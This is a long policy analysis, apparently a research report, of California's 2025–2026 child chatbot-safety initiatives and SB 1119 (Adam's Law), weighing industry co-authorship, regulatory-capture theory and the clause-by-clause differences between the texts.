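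The sympathy that makes a regulator flexible with compliant companies, which is good, can also make it tolerate evasion. Suppose each side scores its four outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, which preserves the even spacing of Scholz's figures. With a compliant company, being strict is worth 4 − 3α to the regulator and being flexible is worth 3. With an evader, tolerance is worth 1 + 3α and punishment is worth 2. Once α passes one third, the regulator prefers both to be flexible with a compliant company and to tolerate an evader, so the company does best by cheating.

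They propose adding a public-interest group as a third player. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. If the regulator tolerates evasion, the group can take the company to court. To cheat safely, the company must now win over the regulator and every group with these powers. If each costs the same amount L to win over and there are N groups, the total cost rises from L to (N + 1)L, while the gain from cheating stays the same. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite writes that without a third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power".

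A company could still buy off the group, so Ayres and Braithwaite require its position to be contestable. Members must be able to replace leaders who sell out, and rival groups must be able to take over the role. This doesn't take constant activism, as long as a few people read the reports and can raise the alarm.

A hostile group could also ruin cooperation by attacking companies that comply. Ayres and Braithwaite think exclusion makes this more likely, because a group without information cannot tell honest companies from cheats and does best by attacking them all. The evidence they cite is mixed. Scholz compared workplace-safety enforcement in 34 states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. They reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints filed, which may be a result of poor enforcement. Joseph Rees found that joint safety committees of managers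 and workers agreed on most hazards quickly, often without consulting the regulations. In serious disputes, however, managers refused to do more than the regulations required and workers had to accept it, so cooperation there depended on rules that the company had not written.

Ayres and Braithwaite present tripartism as a theory that needs testing in particular settings. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* criticizes their book, *Responsive Regulation*, for underestimating the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups".

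### Common Sense Media as the third party

The merger had two of tripartism's three parties, a children's group and a company, but no regulator or elected official took part. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed tripartism for enforcing laws that a legislature has already settled. They warned that a single group would be "too narrow a basis" for public participation in writing rules. The later talks on SB 1119 included legislators, several companies and a range of advocates, which came closer to what they had in mind.

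Common Sense Media easily meets one of their conditions for tripartism, which is that the weaker party must have power and information. It is a $34 million organisation with about 140 staff and experience of testing chatbots, and it took part in the negotiation with an initiative of its own. But the merged initiative would not have given it the power to punish. Enforcement was left to the attorney general, and if the attorney general had done nothing, Common Sense Media could not have used the act to sue. Adam's Law lets injured children sue, although legislators narrowed the circumstances in a late amendment, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo. That right is still narrower than one that would let a watchdog act before a child is injured.

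Rival groups were able to challenge Common Sense Media's position, though not by the route the theory describes. In the simplest version of tripartism, the state or an umbrella body of public-interest groups chooses who will negotiate. Common Sense Media gained its place by filing an initiative, and its founder still runs the organization. According to the Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, the backers put the measure on hold after Common Sense Media met opposing groups in February. Those groups had no seat in the negotiations and no formal power, but they could still threaten a public fight. They would have had much less leverage if the measure had already been law.

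It is unclear whether Common Sense Media was itself captured. Its ties to OpenAI date to at least January 2024, when Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership on AI guidelines, educational materials and a selection of family-friendly chatbots. A year later the two began producing training for teachers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI was one of 21 business partners that together contributed about $10 million in a year, just under a third of Common Sense Media's revenue. The organization would not disclose how much of that came from OpenAI.

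The ties have grown since the merger. In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products and publishes the results. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Hendrix puts the institute's annual budget at $20 million, more than half the size of all of Common Sense Media a year earlier. The institute acknowledges on its website (Common Sense Media, *We're crash-testing AI*) that some of its funders make products it tests.

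The group's safeguards give funders no say over the institute's tests or publications and bar funders' current employees from its advisory board. Common Sense Media's *Partner with us!* states that funding never influences its policy positions. Reed told Hendrix that the institute would not do advocacy, which should keep the ratings separate from the lobbying. But the institute operates under Common Sense Media, whose leaders also negotiate over legislation, and the ban on funders' employees covers only the advisory board.

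Common Sense Media's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its policies are, and a thoroughly captured group would be unlikely to behave as it has. It sponsored AB 1064 while it was OpenAI's partner, and it rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". When the federal government issued an order against state AI laws, Common Sense Media said the industry's race for engagement "already has a body count". Steyer says he will work with partners and criticise them, and that those who dislike this should stay away.

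But most of these examples date from before the institute had industry funding, and a group that rates companies harshly can still give way in private negotiations. In January the group gave up the right to sue. Money may have played no part, since OpenAI's rival measure was reason enough to compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite also point out that capture often happens without payment, because people who work together for years prefer to avoid a fight.

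## The case that co-authorship leads to weak rules

Critics of the merged initiative made two separate objections. They argued that a company will write narrow definitions, light penalties and limits on lawsuits into any rule that binds it, whether the rule goes to voters or to a legislature. They also objected to using a ballot initiative, because they said even a fair text should go through a public process in which elected legislators can revise it before and after it becomes law.

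The coalition that wrote to OpenAI in March 2026 objected to both the author and the venue. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," its members wrote in a passage that EPIC quoted, and they added that a ballot initiative was the wrong place to try. Encode AI and Fairplay objected mainly to the author. In a statement that Fairplay published, they rejected "industry writing its own rules" on protecting children and promised to fight any bill in the legislature with the same content. State senator Steve Padilla took nearly the reverse position. He called the merged text a significant breakthrough but still wanted lawmakers to handle the subject.

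### The charges against the text

The most specific charges against OpenAI's drafting are in the letter of 4 February that Common Cause published. The signers first objected to the definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The text that Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed defined a "child safety risk" as a foreseeable risk of severe harm, and companies had to assess, reduce and publish a policy on only those risks. A company's annual assessment could therefore omit the risk that its chatbot would make a 13-year-old anxious or withdrawn, as long as no physical injury was foreseeable. Some duties, such as the limits on romantic role-play, did not depend on the definition of severe harm.

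Avoiding vagueness is a legitimate reason to draft narrowly, but a drafter with only that concern could have defined psychological harm more exactly, for example by requiring a diagnosis, instead of leaving it out. Physical injury is easier to identify. In June 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that AB 2023, one of the legislature's own chatbot bills, did not separate everyday disappointment or loneliness from severe psychological harm, and that developers would have to predict how a hypothetical child of a particular age would react to a chatbot's words (CalChamber, 2026).

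The signers also objected to how the act would be enforced. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and penalties were capped at $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for a wilful one. By the signers' reading, these penalties applied only to procedural breaches, so the attorney general could seek nothing for the injury itself. Parents could not sue under the act, and nobody could use a breach of it to bring a claim under California's general law on unfair business practices. The initiative also appeared to bar class actions, under any law, over harm that AI causes to children. A class action lets people with similar claims sue together, which matters when each claim is too small to pay for a lawyer. This clause went further than the others because it would have limited claims that families could already bring under other laws.

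Other charges concerned what a company could keep secret or decide for itself. Auditors' reports would go to the attorney general, who could publish common findings but not identify the companies at fault. Researchers would need the attorney general's approval to see company data. When a child seemed to be at risk, the company could withhold an alert from a linked parent if it had a reasonable basis to think the alert was against the child's interests. This exception might protect a child with a violent parent, but the signers objected that the initiative let a technology company judge the child's interests without any guidance on how to do so.

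The signers' claim that the ban on selling children's data probably did not apply to OpenAI looks doubtful. They reasoned that the ban covered only businesses under the state's consumer privacy act and that OpenAI was a nonprofit, but CalMatters had reported in January that California and Delaware had already agreed to let OpenAI restructure. A related charge does not depend on OpenAI's legal form. The signers feared that the ban's exception for "business purposes" would let companies train models on what children tell a chatbot in confidence.

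If the signers read the text correctly, it would have required companies to do a good deal in advance, such as assessments and audits, but exposed them to little liability if a child was harmed. A large company would probably prefer that balance, because it can budget for an audit, while its exposure to lawsuits grows with its number of users. The letter does not show who wanted each clause, though, and a children's group that cared most about audits might have conceded on lawsuits to get them.

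### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave economists their name for alliances between companies and moral campaigners. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers contribute some of the money they expect to make from the regulation.

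The bootleggers care about the details of a rule, so they would back a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, although Baptists might welcome either. Yandle's best illustration is a provision of the 1977 Clean Air Act that required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions could have served the environmentalists' purpose without protecting the eastern mines.

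Parts of the California story fit the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said openly that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and lawmakers, which is what the Baptists provide in the theory. The coalition that OpenAI later funded fits even better, since Gizmodo reported that some of the people involved did not know who was paying.

But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, whereas critics say OpenAI would have profited from what the initiative left out, such as psychological harm and class actions, and from heading off a stricter law. The moral ally lends credibility in both cases, but the bootleggers' public gets an expensive rule that shelters established firms, while the initiative would have given the public too little protection.

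A rule can be strong even when bootleggers support it. The Sunday laws closed the bars, as the Baptists wanted. Yandle's account is more useful as a reason to read the clauses closely, because campaigners may focus on the principle and leave the details to the company. Common Sense Media said it had written the merged initiative. If so, it was unusual among campaigners in working on the details itself, and it shares responsibility for the ones its former allies disliked.

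### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain from a rule that is expensive to obey if the expense hurts its competitors more. A firm that cuts prices to drive out a rival gives up some of its own revenue. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that raising the rival's costs has advantages over cutting prices, and can be profitable even if the rival stays in business, because a high-cost competitor is easier to compete against. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) extended the idea to regulation that special interests seek in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*.

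Audits are one example. The merged initiative would have made each provider pay for an independent audit every year, and it defined a provider as anyone who makes a covered AI system available to a user in the state, with no minimum size. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $500,000 whatever the size of the company, and that every company earns $50 a year from each subscriber before paying for the audit.

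| | Large company | Small rival |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 2,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Yearly profit before the audit | $100 million | $400,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Audit cost per subscriber | $0.25 | $62.50 |
| Yearly profit after the audit | $99.5 million | Loss of $100,000 |

The small rival loses money and closes. The large company pays the same $500,000 but can recover it by gaining 10,000 subscribers at $50 each. If five such rivals close, 40,000 people need another chatbot, and the large company gains more than it paid once more than a quarter of them choose its product. A charge of 25 cents per subscriber would cost the large company the same $500,000 but each small rival only $2,000, so no company in this example would have to close.

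Large companies appear to respond to this incentive. Researchers writing in ProMarket analysed more than 20,000 lobbying reports that mention specific regulatory costs, and found that larger firms were significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules with fixed costs. This finding describes a pattern across the US economy and doesn't establish the motive in any one case. A large firm may support a strict rule because it already complies, or because it wants to be seen supporting it.

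There is little sign that OpenAI wanted audits in California in order to burden competitors. Trade associations had fought audits, and OpenAI seems to have accepted them as part of its bargain with Common Sense Media. Industry groups argued against regulation by citing its effect on small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), warned that AB 1064 would particularly burden small and mid-sized businesses, and CalChamber made a similar argument about smaller developers under AB 2023. They may be right, but if their argument had succeeded, larger companies would also have avoided the rules.

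This mechanism is somewhat at odds with the charge that the rules are weak, because it predicts demanding rules. Both can be true if the rules are expensive to follow but provide little protection, as with an expensive audit of whether a company has met narrow duties. The definition of severe harm therefore matters more to the critics' case than the audit does.

### Control of information

A company that drafts a rule knows things about its product that its partner and the voters do not. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), such gaps in knowledge make regulatory capture more likely, as do rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

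The clause on alerting parents shows how this could affect wording. It applied when the AI system "determines" that a child's account shows a material risk of severe harm. OpenAI can study how its system classifies real conversations, and could presumably estimate how many alerts a given phrase would produce. Common Sense Media can test ChatGPT by posing as a teenager, but it cannot count the real conversations that fall just short of the threshold. Two phrases that look equally protective might produce very different numbers of alerts, and only OpenAI could know. Even the figure critics cited against the company, on users who talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, came from OpenAI. Keeping the audit reports confidential would have preserved much of OpenAI's advantage in information after the law took effect.

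In one version of the concern, known as information capture, companies gain control over regulators by supplying them with large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract each comment's citations, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were also not reliably more likely to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies achieve information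 capture through public comments alone.

This is fairly good evidence that companies do not overwhelm federal officials with studies, at least through this channel. It has less bearing on who should draft a rule, because a company's advantage lies mostly in unpublished data, which a count of citations would miss. Public comments also let universities and advocacy groups supply their own evidence, as they evidently did. In a private negotiation over wording, only the negotiating parties can do that. Tran and colleagues add that AI companies have far more influence than other groups through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

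### What would count against the objection to the author

Liability terms are the best test of the claim that companies write weak rules. A company can often argue that a technical duty is unworkable, but that argument is harder to make about a family's right to sue. If an AI company drafted a measure that let injured families sue it and did not restrict class actions, the claim would be much less convincing.

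OpenAI took a small step in that direction when it supported SB 1119, which lets injured children sue. But legislators chose those terms, so the endorsement is evidence only of what OpenAI will accept, which may be much stricter than what it would write itself.

The objection would also weaken if texts that no company had drafted had the same gaps. The cause would then be the industry's general influence, and keeping companies out of the drafting would not close the gaps. California's experience with SB 243 offers some evidence of this, and it also poses a problem for the objection to the venue.

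### The objection to the venue

Senator Steve Padilla made this objection before the merger, when OpenAI announced its December initiative. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, his office accused the company of trying to "hijack" his law, SB 243. OpenAI's measure used SB 243's language but would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses for further chatbot protections. Padilla had meant the law as a first step and was already planning to strengthen it through another bill, SB 300, with stricter age checks and a duty to keep sexually explicit material out of chatbots' conversations with minors.

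Most of the wording was the legislature's own, so this dispute separates objections to the venue from objections to the author unusually well. Padilla accepted the provisions as an ordinary law but rejected them as an initiative because of what legislators could do with them afterwards. John Bennett of CITED made the same point about the merged text to KQED, arguing that lawmakers could not simply return in a year or two to deal with new dangers, even though the technology was changing quickly.

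Padilla also argued that legislative hearings let the wider public comment. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told KQED that legislators have "both the role and responsibility" to protect California's children and speak for their constituents. Both had an institutional interest in making these arguments, since an initiative would have taken the subject partly out of their hands. That interest is a reason to check the arguments against the legislature's record, though not to dismiss them.

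The usual reply is that companies lobby legislatures too, and the history of SB 243 supports that reply. Haworth (2025), the executive director of Tech Oversight California, withdrew the group's support for the bill on 7 September 2025, three days after late amendments. The amendments removed independent audits, delayed reporting duties until July 2027 and exempted video games and smart speakers. They also made protections for minors depend on an operator's "actual knowledge" of a user's age, a standard that Haworth said operators could easily ignore.

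Five months later Haworth signed the letter that criticised the merged initiative for exempting video games and voice assistants. Legislators had already put similar exemptions into SB 243 without OpenAI as co-author, so co-authorship cannot fully explain them. The merged initiative, which OpenAI helped to write, required independent audits and technology to estimate users' ages. On those two points, it required more of companies than SB 243, which had gone through public hearings.

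The fate of AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill, suggests the same. After the Senate narrowed the bill, CCIA (2025) acknowledged in a letter that the amendments "generally improve" it but still opposed it. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* reported that lawsuits could follow if Newsom signed. He then vetoed it, though he may have believed his stated reason without industry prompting. Still, companies were able to press for amendments and then for a veto. An initiative written by someone else would have denied them both opportunities.

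The reply shows that legislators can weaken rules too, but Padilla's point about revision mostly still holds. Legislators cut the audits from SB 243, but ten months later, by July 2026, they had written an annual audit into SB 1119. According to Padilla's office, the same change would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house if voters had approved OpenAI's December text in the meantime.

Evidence from more laws could still weaken Padilla's case. If legislators seldom reopened technology laws, or did so mainly to weaken them, the power to revise would matter little, and a high bar to amendment might protect a strong measure. Yandle gives some reason to expect few revisions, arguing that a rule produced by a hard-won political bargain is hard to reform, and legislatures make such bargains routinely. Padilla's case would also be weaker if hearings rarely led to changes that outside groups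 had asked for. California's legislators did return to chatbots within a year of passing SB 243, but they did so after a boy's death, a veto and a well-funded initiative had kept the subject in the news, and few laws get that much attention.

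## Who decided the wording: four California texts compared

Common Sense Media's own initiative would have banned some AI products for anyone under 18 and let families claim large damages, while OpenAI's first draft would have added almost nothing to existing law. The merged initiative would have protected children more than OpenAI's draft but less than Common Sense Media's. Adam's Law, which legislators passed less than eight months later, is stricter than the merged text on most points but weaker on audits and on alerts to parents.

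*A.G. File No. 2025-025* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025) describes the amended version of Common Sense Media's initiative. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) sets out OpenAI's first draft. Hiltachk's firm, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, filed the merged text that replaced that draft. GovBuddy reproduces the enacted text of Adam's Law.

| | Common Sense Media's initiative | OpenAI's first draft | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
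|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI products that children use, or that process their data; companion chatbots, including those in video games and voice assistants | Companion chatbots, with exceptions for some video games and voice assistants | Consumer chatbots in general, except narrow-topic tools, business tools and voice assistants | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them |
| Outright bans | Products of "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, including chatbots capable of encouraging harmful behaviour | None | Advertising based on a child's activity elsewhere; sale of a child's data without parental consent; designs that obstruct safety features | Advertising based on a child's activity elsewhere or personal data from chats; any sale of data from a child's use; manipulative designs |
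| Definition of harm | "Actual harm", including serious injury or death | None; anyone with an "injury in fact" can sue | Significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, grave privacy intrusion, unlawful discrimination |
| Age checks | None in the official analysis | None; some duties apply to users known to be minors | Age estimation, or a signal from the device or app store | A signal from the device or app store, with a fallback, or child protections for every user |
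| Audits | Independent; summaries in a public database | None; a published yearly report on suicide prevention | Yearly; full reports confidential, summaries public | Every two years, the first by 2029; full reports confidential, summaries public |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | None | $1,000 per violation; $10,000 if wilful or for false information | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent; $15,000 if intentional |
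| Private lawsuits | $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times actual damages | $1,000 per violation or actual damages | $1,000 or actual damages for SB 243's duties; none for the new duties | Actual damages, for breaches of the main protections for children |
| Vote to amend | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Simple majority |

### What Common Sense Media gave up

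Common Sense Media wanted the state Department of Justice to sort children's AI products into four classes by risk. No company could have offered a product in the top class to anyone under 18. That class included systems that collect a child's fingerprints or facial measurements, and companion chatbots capable of encouraging harmful behaviour. Because the rule covered chatbots merely capable of this, a company might have had to withdraw a product that had never harmed anyone. Governor Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a similar worry.

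The merged initiative had no such classes and banned no products. A company could have offered a chatbot to children of any age if it assessed the risks and took reasonable steps to reduce them. The merged initiative also dropped the original's risk labels, which the California Attorney General's official summary of the original, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), mentions in its first sentence.

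State penalties fell from $25,000 per violation to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. Private damages for breaches of the new rules fell to zero. If a company's failures cost a family $400,000 and a court counted ten violations, Common Sense Media's initiative would have let the family claim $1.2 million, which is three times its loss, because that is more than $5,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, the family can claim the $400,000 and its lawyers' fees. Under the merged initiative, it would have had to show that the company had also broken one of SB 243's older duties or another state law to claim damages.

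Common Sense Media had also proposed damages against AI and social media companies that fail to take appropriate steps to avoid injuring children. This proposal would have covered much more than chatbots, and the merged text contains no equivalent.

Both sides may have contributed to the definition of severe harm that critics attacked. Common Sense Media's first filing let children sue for "actual harm", and the examples MultiState lists (serious bodily injury, self-harm and death) are all physical. But that definition only determined who could sue, and the ban on certain chatbots applied whether or not anyone had been harmed. In the merged text, the definition of severe harm determined which risks a company had to look for.

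The definition also affected duties that look independent of it. For example, companies had to take reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders, but a later clause excused them from steps beyond what was reasonable and consistent with their "documented Child Safety Risks", which were risks of severe harm. A company could have argued that eating disorders were not among its documented risks.

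### What OpenAI accepted beyond its first draft

OpenAI's first draft added no duties to those in SB 243 and reused the chapter number, heading and opening definition that the California Legislature had given that law. The new provisions, which Hiltachk added at the end, were the two-thirds threshold for amendments and a conflict clause that singled out Common Sense Media's initiative by name. The findings at the front blamed "opponents of AI" for trying to block the existing law.

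Five weeks later he filed a text under which companies would have had to:

- estimate each user's age range, and apply default safeguards where they could not determine it;
- assess risks to children every year, document the steps taken to reduce them, and publish a child safety policy;
- alert a linked parent, by default, if a child's account showed a material risk of severe harm;
- take reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders or dangerous stunts;
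- try to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human or conscious, or from encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents;
- give parents control over memory, time limits and the use of a child's data for training, and let them block access for children under 13;
- pay for an independent audit every year and send the full report to the attorney general;
- stop showing children advertising based on their activity on other sites and services;
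- get parental consent before selling a child's data, subject to exceptions;
- accept reports of safety incidents from parents, teachers, researchers and others.

The merged text also applied to more products. OpenAI's draft covered chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, while the merged text covered most consumer software that mainly simulates human conversation. The merged text's $1,000 penalty was much smaller than Common Sense Media's $25,000, but it was still an increase on OpenAI's draft, which had no state penalties.

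### Lawsuits, secrecy and encrypted chats

The critics' most serious charge was that the merged initiative would make it harder for families to go to court. Section 22605, on enforcement, supports part of this claim.

Subdivision (a) keeps the private right of action that SB 243 created for breaches of its own duties, such as the duty to have a suicide protocol. Press reports that this right was gone were therefore correct only about the new duties. The signers of the letter that Common Cause published had complained that only the attorney general could enforce those new duties and that a breach could not support an unfair competition claim. Subdivisions (b) and (d) confirm both points.

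Their charge about class actions is weaker. It rests on subdivision (c), under which nothing in subdivision (b) stops a child, or a parent acting for the child, from suing individually, rather than as part of a class, for damages for actual harm under other state law. On its face, this preserves a right and forbids nothing. It qualifies only subdivision (b), which concerns enforcement of the new duties, so nothing in section 22605 expressly bars a class action for, say, negligence.

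A defence lawyer could still have argued that the initiative ended class actions. Courts tend to assume that drafters chose their words for a reason, and drafters who saved individual claims but left out class actions may have meant to end the latter. A parent suing for his or her own loss, and not on the child's behalf, could have met the same argument. Against that argument, OpenAI's first draft repeated a section of SB 243 under which the chapter's remedies add to those in other laws. The merged text neither repeats nor deletes that section, so the section would presumably have stayed in force. The letter's signers were right to write only that the initiative "appears to" protect companies from class actions.

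They were less careful in other parts of their letter. They objected that a company had to alert parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the duty applied once there was a "material risk" of it. They correctly said that full audit reports would be confidential, but they left out the requirement to publish a high-level summary of each report within 90 days. They also omitted the attorney general's power to share specific audit information on confidential terms with researchers and child-safety groups, possibly including Common Sense Media. It is unclear whether the published summaries would have named companies.

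Encryption matters here because a family that sues will usually want the child's chat logs. Section 22601(h) defines encrypted user content as content that a company cannot read "without notice to the user or customer". Under the same section, nothing in the chapter requires a company to weaken its encryption to read or disclose such content. Section 22604.3(a)(6) lets companies comply with the rules on audit reports and public disclosure without decrypting it.

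Both clauses limit only what the initiative itself could require. A judge who ordered a company to hand over chat logs in a negligence case would rely on other law, and neither clause mentions court orders. The clauses would have mattered more for safety checks, because the attorney general could not have used the initiative to make a company decrypt stored chats and look for warnings it had missed.

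### What legislators kept, added and dropped

Legislators clearly worked from the merged text. According to a summary by California legislative staff, the June version of SB 1119 required a company assessing risks to consider five things, including differences between age groups and "empirical data from actual use". The merged initiative lists the same five in the same order and almost the same words. The list was removed before the bill passed, but the enacted definitions of a child safety policy and a parental control still follow the initiative closely, as does the rule against a chatbot soliciting gifts or purchases to keep a relationship going.

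The most important addition was the definition of harm. Companies must now look for physical injury, psychological harm, financial loss, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The psychological harm must be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so a company might argue that the definition leaves out harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer.

Legislators also turned options into defaults. The merged initiative would have given parents tools to switch off a chatbot's memory or set a time limit. Under Adam's Law, push notifications are off by default, as memory generally is, and children are limited to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The law is also stricter on romance. The merged initiative would have restricted romantic role-play only if it was sexually explicit, told the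 child to engage in sexual conduct or materially interfered with real relationships. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures against any expression of romantic interest in a child.

Adam's Law requires a company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot to keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help a family in court, and none of the three initiative texts seems to have had an equivalent requirement. Penalties now multiply with the number of children affected, so one negligent failure that affects 1,000 children can cost a company up to $5 million. The merged initiative set its penalties per violation and did not specify whether such a failure would count as one violation or a thousand. Adam's Law also lets certain other public prosecutors, as well as the attorney general, seek penalties.

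In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the law promised children using chatbots "the most comprehensive digital protections" in the country, including notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Under the enacted text, however, a company facing such a threat can give the child quick access to a crisis line instead of telling the parent. The company must notify the parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The June version had required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk, and the merged initiative had made an alert the default.

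The audit requirement also became weaker. Adam's Law requires a first audit by January 2029 and then one every two years instead of annually, or sooner if a company makes a major change that increases the risk to children. Companies with gross revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption addresses the American Innovators Network's objection, raised on behalf of startups, that audits burden small rivals. It probably also leaves many makers of virtual-friend apps unaudited for years.

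The enacted law is also less open about the results. The merged initiative would have given the attorney general every full report. Under the enacted law, the attorney general receives the company's own summary and can demand the full report, with some redactions, only "for cause". The law also omits the access to audit data that both the merged initiative and the June bill would have given researchers.

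Families gained a right to sue over the main protections for children, including the default settings and the measures against harmful output. They cannot sue under the act over a missing audit or a poor risk assessment. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Punitive damages, which the June version expressly allowed, are no longer on the list of remedies.

The merged initiative would have left families better off in one respect. It kept SB 243's duties towards known minors, which carry damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law repeals those duties and replaces them with stricter ones, for which a family can recover only its actual damages. It may also leave six months in which companies have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. The repeal has no starting date of its own, so it seems to take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California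 laws from 2026 do, but the replacement duties begin on 1 July.

### The clause for companies that bar children

The enacted law has a clause that fits Forlini's report of an exemption for Anthropic, though it exempts companies from less than the report suggests. Under section 21810.5(j), most of the law applies only to companies that, after determining users' ages, allow children to use their chatbots. A company that bars children avoids the risk assessments, default settings, advertising limits and audits. It must still check ages by one of the methods in the law and publish a description of its process, and prosecutors can seek penalties if it fails to do so.

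The clause names no company, and OpenAI could use it too by closing ChatGPT to minors. Legislators added it late, on 17 or 28 August. The June version had no such clause, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records no other amendments after that.

A child could still be left unprotected. Suppose a 15-year-old uses a parent's tablet, so the device signals that the user is an adult, and the child comes to harm while talking to a chatbot that is closed to minors. The company has checked the user's age as the law requires, so a prosecutor may have no case. The family's right to sue covers only breaches of duties that do not seem to apply to this company, so the family would need a claim under some other law, which Adam's Law expressly leaves available.

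### How far the wording reveals influence

The amendment threshold is the best evidence that OpenAI's preference prevailed in January. Lawmakers could have amended Common Sense Media's initiative by a simple majority, according to Ballotpedia, but the merged text repeats OpenAI's two-thirds clause word for word. Common Sense Media had not asked for a high threshold when it drafted alone, though an advocacy group might well want one to stop a legislature under industry pressure from weakening its measure.

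Hiltachk was amending his own document, so the standard provisions at the end may instead have survived because nobody objected to them. But somebody did revise that page, since the conflict clause just below no longer names Common Sense Media's initiative. Either way, voters could easily have missed the change, because the Legislative Analyst's Office's analysis of the merged initiative covers its duties and penalties but not the two-thirds threshold.

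Common Sense Media (2026) claimed to have written the merged initiative, and the texts are partly consistent with that. Most of the new duties have no counterpart in OpenAI's first draft, but the general provisions clearly come from it. The texts don't show which side wanted a definition such as "severe harm". OpenAI may have insisted on it, or Common Sense Media may have offered it in exchange for audits.

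Dated objections are better evidence of who decided the wording than a comparison of drafts alone. Business associations had objected that "excessively sycophantic" was too subjective, and the enacted law instead refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The associations probably caused that change, though the new phrase is hardly less subjective. The final text also drops the 48-hour deadline for deleting children's conversations and excludes information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. It appears to let companies with effective safeguards turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. The changes on deletion and memory are consistent with OpenAI's defence of memory as a safety feature, but any of the other AI companies in the talks could have made the same case.

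Some changes may have had nothing to do with companies. The spring version of SB 1119 required the attorney general to adopt regulations and publish a yearly report on the audits. In May, California legislative staff warned of significant costs for the regulations and major annual costs for the report. The enacted text contains neither requirement. Companies may have welcomed their removal, but a tight state budget would explain it just as well.

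Business groups expected to do better in the legislature than at the ballot. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March version of the bill unless it was amended, but called it a step in the right direction and welcomed a process in which "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". Business groups did do better on audits, at least. OpenAI had accepted a yearly audit for every company in a text filed by its own lawyer, while elected legislators, who controlled every word of Adam's Law, settled for a weaker requirement.

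## Earlier safety initiatives written by the regulated industry

Companies wrote ballot measures about the hazards of their own business long before OpenAI did. Between 1990 and 2019, tobacco, vaping, gambling and farming interests put at least six such measures to American voters. Each looked like a protective rule but was milder than one that lawmakers had passed or campaigners had proposed, and voters rejected all six.

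Most of the dollar figures below come from campaign-finance disclosures. Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues (1995) compiled the 1994 disclosures in *Undermining Popular Government*, and Bauer (2007) compiled the 2006 disclosures in *Smoking Showdown*. The figures for 1990 and 2019 are partial counts made during the campaigns.

| Measure | Main backers | Money for it | Money for the stricter side | Yes vote | Stricter rule at stake |
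|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 135, California, 1990 | Farm and food industry groups | Over $3 million | — | 30.4% | Proposition 128, which also failed |
| Proposition 188, California, 1994 | Philip Morris and other tobacco companies | $18.9 million | $1.3 million | 29.3% | About 300 local ordinances and two state laws, which survived |
| Proposition 206, Arizona, 2006 | RJ Reynolds | $8.8 million | $1.8 million | 43% | Proposition 201, which passed with 55% |
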